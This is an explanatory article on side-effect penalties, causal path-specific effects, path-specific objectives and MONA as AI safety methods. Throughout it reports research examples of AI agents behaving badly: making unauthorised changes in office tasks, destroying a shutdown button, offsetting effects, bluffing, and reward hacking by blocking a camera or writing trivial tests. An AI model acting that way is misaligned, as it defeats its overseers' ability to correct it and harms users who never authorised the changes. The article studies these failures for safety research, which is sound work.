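# Deciding which causal paths a task requires when the causal graph depends on the level of detail

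## What does it mean to divide an agent's effects by causal path?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a robot that moves boxes or a program that answers email. Its actions usually change more than the goal requires. Researchers call these unnecessary changes side effects, and one family of safety proposals subtracts a penalty for them from the score that the agent maximises. Such a penalty needs a rule for telling side effects from intended effects. One candidate rule divides effects by causal path, the chain of causes and effects through which an action influences the world. Someone marks the paths that the task requires, and the penalty applies only to influence along the others.

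### Side effects and the penalty on change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over if that is the quickest way through. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and no list of possible disruptions would be complete. The paper therefore discusses penalising change to the environment in general.

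Language-model agents now produce side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models, from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first and any change counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal still included an unauthorised change. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model fails if it also comments on a linked internal ticket.

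*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a workable test for whether such a change is unnecessary. Among other conditions, a careful and competent agent must have been able to complete the task without producing the outcome. For example, a user who wants to run a script may well ask the agent to make the file executable, but the agent usually doesn't need to make it writable by every account on the machine.

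Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general penalty as a subtraction. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s has moved from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The starting state makes a poor baseline, because an agent that pays for every departure from it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A common alternative compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing is then the baseline action.

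A penalty of this form also applies to the task's own effects. A robot that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and a broken egg is as irreversible as a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues relied on β to make the reward for the omelette outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while keeping the penalty for the vase larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through it. This works when the task's own effect is modest. But suppose the task changes the world by 1,000 units, on whatever scale d uses, and finishing it earns a reward of 1. The agent will act only if β is below 1/1,000. The penalty for a side effect of 10 units is then less than 1% of the reward, so a shortcut worth 2% of the reward outweighs it.

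Krakovna and colleagues identified another failure, which they named offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. In their simulations, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. This incentive disappears if the baseline at each step is instead what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues illustrated a problem with this second baseline, using an agent that opens a door on its way to the shop. Wind will come through the open door and break a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has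 no reason to shut the door.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a grimmer example of offsetting: an agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it was. The article considers an obvious fix, exempting every follow-on effect, meaning every effect causally downstream of the task having been achieved. People living longer would then not count against the agent. But this can also exempt harmful effects, as in the task of painting all cars pink, a stock example in Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). If the agent paints with pink nanomachines that copy themselves, their spread follows from the cars having been painted, just as the owners' surprise at the new colour does, so a blanket exemption covers both. The article calls for a way to separate the two effects without simply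 calling one good and the other bad. Sorting effects by causal path is an attempt to do this, and it requires some concepts from the study of causation.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. A structural causal model also gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents influences the model leaves out.

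The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a noise-free model of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks to the level of the flame (1 is rare, 3 is well done). If all these conditions hold and the knob is at 3, the meat comes out well done.

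Unlike a table of correlations, such a model represents interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, overriding its usual causes. In the model, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave every other equation unchanged. If we set the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because the effects of an intervention only run forward along the arrows. We can therefore use the model to work out what would have happened under a different action, which we need to know to compute a penalty that compares an action with a baseline action.

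Y(a) is the value that an outcome Y takes when an intervention sets the action to a. The total effect of a, relative to a baseline action b, is Y(a) − Y(b). This difference includes the action's effects along every causal path.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, showed how to take the lump apart. In one of his examples a drug treats a disease and also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own influence on the disease, or alters how well the drug works. So the drug acts on recovery by two routes, one direct and one through aspirin. The total effect describes how much good the drug does given how patients actually behave. A manufacturer who hopes to remove the headaches needs a different number, namely how much good the drug would do if each patient took only the aspirin they would have taken without it. That number is the natural direct effect:

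Y(drug, aspirin as without the drug) − Y(no drug)

The natural indirect effect reverses the arrangement. It withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it:

Y(no drug, aspirin as with the drug) − Y(no drug)

Pearl uses the term "controlled effect" for a third quantity, the drug's effect when aspirin is fixed at one dose for everybody. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. With aspirin fixed at a positive dose, the controlled direct effect is a cure. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount this patient takes without the drug, which is none, and the drug alone does nothing.

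Employment law, another of Pearl's examples, already distinguishes acceptable causal paths from unacceptable ones. In a discrimination case, the employer has to show that an applicant's sex or race did not directly influence the hiring decision. Any influence through the applicant's qualifications, however large, is outside the dispute.

### The path-specific effect

When an action can affect an outcome by more than two routes, "direct" and "indirect" are too coarse. The general notion is the path-specific effect, which is the change in the outcome when the action's influence passes only along chosen paths and everything else behaves as it would under the baseline action. Pearl defined it by choosing the arrows that make up these paths and modifying the model. In the modified model, the direct causes that reach a variable by a chosen arrow remain inputs to its equation. Its other direct causes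 are held constant at the values they would have had under the baseline action, with the noise unchanged. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, says more simply that the action is treated as active along the chosen paths and as baseline along all the others.

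In Pearl's example, X influences Z and W, Z influences W and Y, and W influences Y. Three paths lead from X to Y, and the chosen one is X→Z→W→Y. Suppose Z = X, W = Z + X and Y = Z + W, and X changes from 0 to 1. Then Z becomes 1, W becomes 2 and Y becomes 3, so the total effect on Y is 3. For the path-specific effect, we compute Z from the new X, which gives 1. We then compute W from the new Z but the old X, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, and Y from this new W but the old Z, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. The effect along the chosen path is therefore 1 of the total 3.

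That calculation gave Z two values at once, 1 when computing W and 0 when computing Y. No experiment can do this with a real variable. A variable like Z, which lies on both a chosen and an excluded path, is called a recanting witness. Pearl noted that data cannot in general determine the effect in this example, even when the noise terms are independent of one another. Someone who knows the full equations can still compute it, as above.

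Dividing an agent's effects by path is easier when the chosen and excluded paths split at the action and share no later variable before the outcome. It is then enough to feed different values of the action into different arrows, which *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) calls an edge intervention. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) bases an objective for training agents on path-specific effects.

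### A robot that paints a car

The pink-car task can be cut down to a model small enough to check by hand. A robot has to paint one car pink, and it has three actions. A = 0 means doing nothing, which is the baseline. A = 1 means using ordinary pink paint. A = 2 means using pink paint full of particles that copy themselves. Two variables respond directly to the action:

- C = 1 if the car is pink, and 0 otherwise. Both paints give C = 1.
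- R = 1 if the robot has released particles, and 0 otherwise. Only A = 2 gives R = 1.

The outcome is the amount of change in the surroundings, Y = C + 10R. The single unit from C stands for small consequences such as the owner noticing the new colour and telling the neighbours. The ten units from R stand for particles eating into whatever is parked nearby. There is no noise.

Two paths connect the action to the surroundings, A→C→Y and A→R→Y. A task label marks a path as required by the task, so effects along that path are not penalized. A→C→Y has a task label because the task requires the car to be pink, and A→R→Y has none. We can now define "side effect" more strictly than "unnecessary change", as an effect of the agent's action that reaches the world along a path without a task label.

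The labelled effect of particle paint is the change in Y from its baseline of 0 when the arrow to C receives A = 2 and the arrow to R receives A = 0. This gives C = 1, R = 0 and Y = 1, so the labelled effect is 1. Swapping the two inputs gives C = 0, R = 1 and an unlabelled effect of 10. The penalty is the absolute value of the unlabelled effect.

| Action | C | R | Y | Labelled effect | Unlabelled effect | Penalty |
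|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, ordinary paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, particle paint | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a pink car earns the robot a reward of 5. With labels, doing nothing scores 0, ordinary paint scores 5, and particle paint scores 5 − 10β, so ordinary paint is best for every positive β. A penalty on the total effect would also rank ordinary paint above particle paint, at 5 − β against 5 − 11β, but once β exceeds 5, leaving the car alone would score highest. Labels therefore let the designer raise β to be more cautious without discouraging the task. The robot also gains nothing by hiding the car from its owner to cancel the one unit of change that the new colour causes, since that unit is not penalized.

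In the table, the labelled and unlabelled effects add up to the total (1 + 10 = 11) because Y is linear. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in the linear case. They no longer do if we add an interaction term. For example, if the particles copy faster on fresh paint, so that Y = C + 10R + 5CR, particle paint changes the surroundings by 16. The labelled effect is still 1 and the unlabelled effect is still 10, because the first is calculated with R = 0 and the second with C = 0, and either makes the new term zero. The penalty therefore leaves out the other 5 units of damage, which neither path causes alone.

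Shpitser makes the two parts add up to the total effect by defining the second as what remains after subtracting the effect along the chosen paths. The unlabelled effect is then 16 − 1 = 15. This looks like the better convention for a penalty, since it compares what actually happened with the same pink car and no particles. If the particles were harmless except on fresh paint, with Y = C + 10CR, the first method would put the unlabelled effect of particle paint at 0, giving the robot no reason to avoid it, while the remainder method would put it at 10. Pearl's patient, for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin, has the same structure. With the plain equation Y = C + 10R, the two conventions agree.

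But both calculations used a model with separate nodes for the colour of the car and for the particles. The penalty applied to the particle paint because its damage had its own path, which the designer could leave unlabelled. The definition of a path-specific effect does not require a model to have those two nodes. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Directness is relative to a variable set". Whether one thing is a direct cause of another, and which paths are available for labelling, depend on which other variables the modeller has included. If the designer recorded only the state of the car's paintwork, with ordinary paint and particle paint as two of its values, there would be only one path from the action to the surroundings to label. The paint and the damage would be the same as before, but the penalty might not still be 10.

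## How can an agent be trained on only some of its causal paths?

A side-effect penalty keeps the agent's reward but subtracts from it for effects along unlabelled paths. Another approach uses the same division of effects but gives the agent no reward for what it gains along certain paths. A system that recommends articles would then be rewarded for showing people what they like, but not for clicks it gained by changing what they like. The idea dates from a short online post in 2016, and a 2022 paper developed it into a training method.

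### Ignoring one channel

Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, describe an agent that maximises its reward signal. A program's source code, which they call B, determines that signal, so the agent could increase its reward by rewriting the code. They wanted an objective under which the agent would ignore any effect of its action through B and so have no reason to change it.

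Their definition uses the agent's action twice. Let d be the probabilities with which the agent actually takes each action, and let d′ be an alternative set of probabilities. The value of the alternative is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′, C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

where C is the outcome, U is its utility, and do(·) marks an intervention. The agent's actual behaviour d fixes the channel B, and the alternative d′ fixes everything else. The behaviour d is a solution if no alternative scores higher than d itself.

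Taylor and Olah illustrate this with an agent that has a shutdown button. If the button is unpressed, utility is the number of paperclips made. If it is pressed, utility rewards shutting down. The agent has four actions:

| Action | State of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
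| Make 10 paperclips, which leads to shutdown | pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and collects 9. Under the new rule, no single action is a solution. If the agent is certain to shut down at once, the button stays unpressed, but with the button unpressed it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it is certain to make 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, but with the button pressed it would do better to shut down.

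The solution is a mixture of these two actions. If the button is pressed with probability p, shutting down is worth 10p and making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, which happens when the agent chooses each action half the time. Both are then worth 5, while pressing the button is worth 2.5 and destroying it is worth 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. But its actual utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips exactly when the button will be pressed and shuts down exactly when it will not.

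The same gap appears in a ten-step version, where a human presses the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips. Taylor and Olah proposed an even mixture of stopping after 7 and stopping after 8. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent could do better by making 8, checking the button, and continuing if nobody had pressed it. In a corrected solution from another comment, the agent has a 5/9 chance of making paperclips until the button stops it, and otherwise shuts down at once. This policy is worth about 5.6 under the rule, but the agent actually gets about 1.1.

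Ignoring a channel can also mean ignoring evidence about it. Another commenter describes an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. In this example, a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent should follow the coin, which would average 2.5. Although the agent cannot influence the button, under Taylor and Olah's rule it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5, because the calculation redraws the button's state independently of the coin that the agent saw.

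A reply posted the same year, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests the simpler method of giving the channel a fixed probability distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Years later, a commenter found that an agent could exploit this by buying a lottery ticket and arranging for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If the fixed distribution gives a 90% chance that the button stays unpressed, the calculation gives the ticket at least a 90% chance of winning, because an unpressed button implies a winning ticket. The loophole exists because the calculation conditions on the button's state, as if the agent had observed it. If the calculation instead treated the button as set by an intervention, the ticket's chance of winning would not change.

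Taylor and Olah expected a more practical obstacle, which is that B would be difficult to define precisely in any real application. In the paperclip game, B is a button with two states, and the designer has already separated it from everything else.

### Robust and delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. At each step, the designer divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. For example, it may be wrong to rank a person's political beliefs at all, and an agent that gains from changing them could do a lot of damage.

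The paper lists other reasons why a reward can be hard to write. The designers may not trust themselves to describe what they want, or the law may forbid an agent to pursue it, as with deliberately moving a market price. If Z is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also disable the punishment for doing so. There may also be a division of roles, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

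An agent can still have a reason to influence Z when Z is left out of its reward. Suppose a recommender gets a point per click, and its reward has no term for users' tastes. Users with predictable tastes are easier to serve, so the recommender can still get clicks by changing their tastes. It then has an instrumental control incentive over those tastes, which means it has an incentive to influence them because doing so raises its utility.

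To remove this incentive, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt train the agent on a causal graph without the arrows from its actions and from S to later values of Z. They cut the arrows from S because the agent could otherwise still influence Z, the delicate state, through S, the robust one. The arrows out of Z remain, so tastes still affect clicks, and the agent still observes Z when it chooses an action.

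For an action a and a baseline action ā, the path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā)

This is a path-specific effect, as defined earlier, where the outcome is the agent's return and the chosen paths are those that avoid Z. To calculate it, the designer must also assume what the agent will do at later steps, and uses the policy that the agent currently expects to follow.

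This calculation avoids the trouble with the coin because it keeps the noise terms unchanged. The coin lands the same way as in the world, and since the agent's action doesn't affect the button, the button's baseline state is its real state. An agent that computed the objective exactly would follow the coin.

In general, no experiment can measure this objective over more than one step, because the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, meaning that it influences the reward both directly and through the delicate state. The paper therefore proposes either computing the objective in a simulator, where the designer can rerun the same situation with a different action, or relying on further assumptions.

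### Filling in the delicate state

With the arrows cut, the designer still needs values for Z. The paper offers three ways to supply them.

- A policy baseline picks a trustworthy default policy and simulates how Z would develop under it. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a simulator of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z changes from one step to the next. It suits cases where the designer knows how the delicate state tends to evolve by itself.
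- A fixed state holds Z at a recorded value, such as its value at the start. This works if Z would have changed little anyway.

Whichever the designer uses, the values must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's current action. Otherwise, the agent could influence them, and its incentive would return. The values also must not depend on the policy being trained, because then the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply.

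A fixed baseline removes the need for Taylor and Olah's mixed solution, but the result then depends on which baseline the designer chooses. Suppose the baseline in the four-action game is shutting down at once, so the button counts as unpressed. The agent then makes 10 paperclips. If the baseline is instead making 10 paperclips, the button counts as pressed, and the agent shuts down at once. The agent doesn't press or destroy the button in either case.

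Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier safety proposals fit this framework. In one, the designer learns a model of users' preferences, freezes it, and uses the frozen model to compute a recommender's rewards, so that the recommender can't gain by changing those preferences. In the paper's terms, this is a fixed state. Others base the reward on what would have happened had the agent acted differently, which corresponds to a policy baseline.

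### Barging and recommending

In the paper's first experiment, an agent in a small world tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options with the person's position fixed on the path. The short way then leads nowhere, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. A separate score, which neither agent was trained on, subtracted 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scored −1 on it and the path-specific agent scored 1.

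They also gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It then sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and took the short way this opened. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the subtraction for barging. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes in the delicate state that it did not try to cause. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

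The penalty would have worked just as well in this world, as the paper acknowledges, because pushing people into rivers is obviously bad. The second experiment deals with an effect that is harder to set a penalty for. It uses a simulated recommender system from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. All users become slightly more interested in the kinds of article they saw.

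Every ten steps, the training process copies the networks with the best scores and discards the worst. This selection can favour a network whose users have become easier to predict, even if nobody designed it to change them. The experiment treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. Its selection scores were computed as if preferences had followed a baseline. The policy baseline used simulated random recommendations, the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at each step, and the fixed state used the initial preferences.

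Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy remained similar, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. In the same study, an older remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first, apparently because it slowed learning, but produced more drift later.

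None of the versions stopped the simulated users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations changed them, because the users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes preferences faster because it keeps showing users the topics they already like. Removing the credit for changed preferences can't prevent this, because accurate recommendations get clicks even when preferences stay the same.

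### Influence without an incentive

The robot from the previous section shows the difference on a smaller scale. Its utility was 5 for a pink car. Suppose the self-copying particles also leave a gloss for which the owner pays 2, so that U = 5C + 2R, where C is whether the car is pink and R is whether particles are released. An ordinary agent prefers the particle paint, which scores 7, to the other paint, which scores 5. If the designer treats R as delicate and holds it at its baseline value of 0, both paints score 5, so the robot has no reason to release particles or to avoid releasing them.

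Suppose that particle paint needs fewer coats, which saves effort worth 0.1. That gain doesn't pass through R, so it still counts. The path-specific agent chooses particle paint, which scores 5.1 against 5 for ordinary paint, and does the same 10 units of damage as before. With the side-effect penalty, particle paint would score 7.1 − 10β, so the agent would choose ordinary paint for any β above 0.21.

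Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, had already distinguished the variables an agent has a reason to manipulate from those it will affect "intentionally or otherwise". A path-specific objective addresses only the first kind, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add a safety condition that the delicate state must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. The preferences in the simulated recommender fail this condition, and so do the particles, because releasing them does harm whatever the robot's reason.

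Stability is hard to establish because no test covers every way an agent might ordinarily behave, though a single harmful example can disprove it. The authors think it is a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, perhaps including political preferences. They also give a counterexample to the second case, in which the content that most interests a user is radicalising. A recommender that optimises only for this user's interest will radicalise them anyway. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises the related objection that an agent can systematically influence a variable even when the graph gives it no incentive to do so.

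Penalties on change have the opposite weakness. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". A penalty on change would give a recommender an incentive to stop its users from developing new interests. A path-specific agent has no such incentive, but it also does nothing about echo chambers, in which recommendations and tastes keep reinforcing each other. Combining the two methods would help with echo chambers but would bring back some of the incentive to keep users' interests from changing.

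Dividing the state into S and Z requires someone to define the vertices of the causal graph, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note is difficult in real settings "where it is unclear how to carve up reality". This is Taylor and Olah's difficulty with defining the channel, applied to a whole graph. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also describe choosing what to treat as delicate as an ethical decision. In their recommender, they counted loyalty as robust, so the networks kept full credit for making users return more often. A designer who worried about compulsive use might count loyalty as delicate, and the networks would then get no credit for the same gain.

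### Later work, from 2023 to 2026

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two simple games. In one, an army that is strong 90% of the time chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. A weak army would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked, so its best policy is to bluff by defending. The researchers removed the arrow from the army's decision to the opponent's during training. The agent then had nothing to gain from the opponent's reaction, so it learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

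In the other game, the agent knows a number and its partner has to guess it. The agent usually gains when the partner guesses right, but in 10% of rounds it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Cutting the arrow between the two players removed the agent's only way to score, and the agent learned nothing. The arrow carried both honest and false reports, and the graph had no separate path for each. A different method, which checked each policy for deception and rejected only the deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. It needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every situation, which is feasible only in games this small.

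An agent that is supposed to teach or persuade would lose much of its usefulness if all its influence on people were cut off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) groups the 2022 paper with attempts to remove all incentives to influence people. The 2024 paper is instead about what an agent should optimise when people's preferences change and some of the changes may be legitimate.

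Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used the same kind of incentive analysis but cut the graph by time. Their target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, credits each action with the rewards that follow later. MONA credits it only with

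immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the current reward and the approval. It may therefore still try to manipulate the overseer.

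In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases, which made the second step easy. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the later success of the code. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA removes credit for everything that happens after the current step, so the designer doesn't have to decide which variables are delicate but does have to choose the length of a step. Each step must be short enough that it can't do unacceptable harm, and MONA doesn't protect against hacks that fit inside one step, such as code that contains the expected answers. In a simulated loan-review task, multi-step reward hacking returned when the overseer's approval was based on letting a frozen model finish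 the job and scoring the result. This kind of approval reopens a path from the action, through its real consequences, to the reward.

The agent also can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from 2025 systems were too limited to justify this drawback, so they recommended against training those systems with MONA, which they intended for much more capable successors.

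*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses another of the original test environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the data released with the original code, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. But the overseer in that MONA experiment had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with a model trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment lasted about a million, so the low success rate may reflect too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence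 of safety, because the agent had learned to do so little.

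## Who decides which paths a task requires?

In the recommender experiment and the car-painting example, the designers classified the effects themselves. An agent with a wider range of tasks will encounter paths that its designer never listed, so the designer needs either a rule for classifying them or a person who can classify them as they come up. Researchers have proposed several rules, and courts and AI companies already use their own methods.

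### Effects downstream of the goal

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a system told to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not strip nearby houses for materials, but its designers can't simply tell it to avoid large effects, because they want the house to improve the family's circumstances for years. In another version, the house is for the system's operator, and a penalty on total change would give the system a reason to build the house but keep the operator out of it.

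They suggest looking for a policy that has the follow-on effects of achieving the goal and few other effects. Most of the labels then follow from the goal, because the designer says which variable represents it and every path through that variable gets a task label. For the robot, whose goal is C = 1, this gives the same labels as before. The designer doesn't have to foresee that the owner will tell the neighbours, or what the neighbours will do about it.

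Taylor and co-authors acknowledge that follow-on effects do not perfectly match intended effects. If a badly designed house eventually collapses, the collapse is a follow-on effect that nobody wanted. The operator would accept spending money on materials, but that is not a follow-on effect because it happens before the house exists. They propose asking the operator about both kinds of cases.

The nanomachine objection from Arbital is harder to resolve by asking, because it concerns what "downstream of the goal" means. In that example the machines are the paint, so their presence on the car both makes it pink and causes them to spread. The spread is downstream of the goal's achievement if that achievement is an event, namely this coat of paint going onto this car. It is not downstream if the achievement is the colour, because nothing would have spread had the car become pink in some other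 way. We reasoned the same way when we calculated the robot's labelled effect with R held at 0. The exemption therefore gives the right answer if we apply it to the colour, provided the model has a variable for the colour that we can set without also setting the particles.

The Arbital article considers another way to separate the spread from the owner's surprise, which is to exempt an effect if it follows from most ways of reaching the goal. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to the owner noticing, and only a few lead to machines overrunning the world. But the result depends on how someone counts the ways. If each brand of paint counts as one way, and a shop stocks nine brands of particle paint and one ordinary brand, then particles follow from nine ways out of ten and their spread would be exempt. The article also points out that an agent told to shut down a nuclear plant should try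 to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some.

### What the task can't do without

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Breaking the vase is therefore a side effect, but breaking eggs for an omelette is not. This definition handles a case that the follow-on rule misses, since the eggs break before there is an omelette, just as the builder spends the money before there is a house.

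On the natural reading, an effect is necessary if every available way of reaching the goal produces it, so whether an effect is necessary depends on which ways are available. While the robot has ordinary paint, it doesn't need to release particles. If the ordinary paint runs out, every remaining way to make the car pink releases particles, so the release becomes necessary and its 10 units of damage are exempt. The robot then scores 5 for using the particle paint, so it uses it. If the designer had instead fixed the labels to the paths, the damage would still count. The robot would score 5 − 10β, and for any β above 0.5 it would not paint the car.

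The release is unnecessary again if waiting for a delivery of ordinary paint counts as one of the available ways to do the task. Whether it counts depends on how long the robot must wait and how much it may spend on the delivery. If the goal included a deadline of noon today, the particles would be necessary once more. *VeriHarm-Bench* uses what a careful and competent agent could have done as its baseline. This is reasonable for coding tasks, where reviewers broadly agree on what competent work looks like, but it gives no guidance for cases where even a careful agent could finish the job only by causing serious harm.

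Necessity is also the wrong test for a task's consequences. The robot could paint the car pink and then hide it under a sheet, so the owner's surprise isn't necessary to the task. Building a house doesn't require anyone to live in it either, so a penalty on all unnecessary effects would bring back the incentive to lock the operator out. The designer could enlarge the goal to "a house with the operator living in it", but the effects on the operator's career and on the local economy would each have to be added too. Necessity is a better guide to the means a task uses and the follow-on rule is a better guide to its consequences, so a designer who relied on only one of them would penalise something that the task's owner plainly accepts.

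The wording of the effect also matters. In one of Krakovna's experiments, an agent in a small grid world has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and the longer route pushes it to a spot from which the agent can move it again. After either route, the agent and the box can never both return to where they started. A penalty based only on whether the starting state is still reachable is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the short one. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". Once the task has required one irreversible act, the agent has no reason to avoid another. The task required moving the box but not moving it into the corner, and a test for "an irreversible change" alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

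Krakovna's own measure avoids the problem by adding a penalty for every possible state of the world that the agent has made harder to reach than it would have been by default. The agent with this penalty took the longer route. The measure does not account for whether a change was necessary, so it still penalises the broken eggs.

### Examples of permitted changes

A designer who can't state a rule may still be able to show the agent what is allowed. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each belongs to a given class, such as "vase" or "broken vase". When its action shifts probability from one class to another, it is penalized in proportion to the shift, unless that kind of change is on a list of permitted changes. The designer can compile the list from recordings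 of acceptable behaviour. Permissions chain together, so a list that allows eggs to become batter and batter to become an omelette also allows eggs to become an omelette.

Whitelisting is attractive because the designer's mistakes tend to be safe. If the designer forgets to list a change, the agent misses an opportunity but does no damage. TurnTrout tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. If the car-painting robot's whitelist allowed nothing except white cars becoming pink, an eaten fence would count against the robot even if its designer had never heard of self-copying paint.

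A whitelist, though, permits a kind of change regardless of how or how often it happens. If it lets a robot crack eggs for an omelette, it also lets the robot crack every egg in the kitchen. If the particles turned all the neighbours' cars pink, the whitelist would exempt that too, because it allows white cars to become pink. A task label on a causal path can be narrower, since it can apply only to this car and the effects of its colour.

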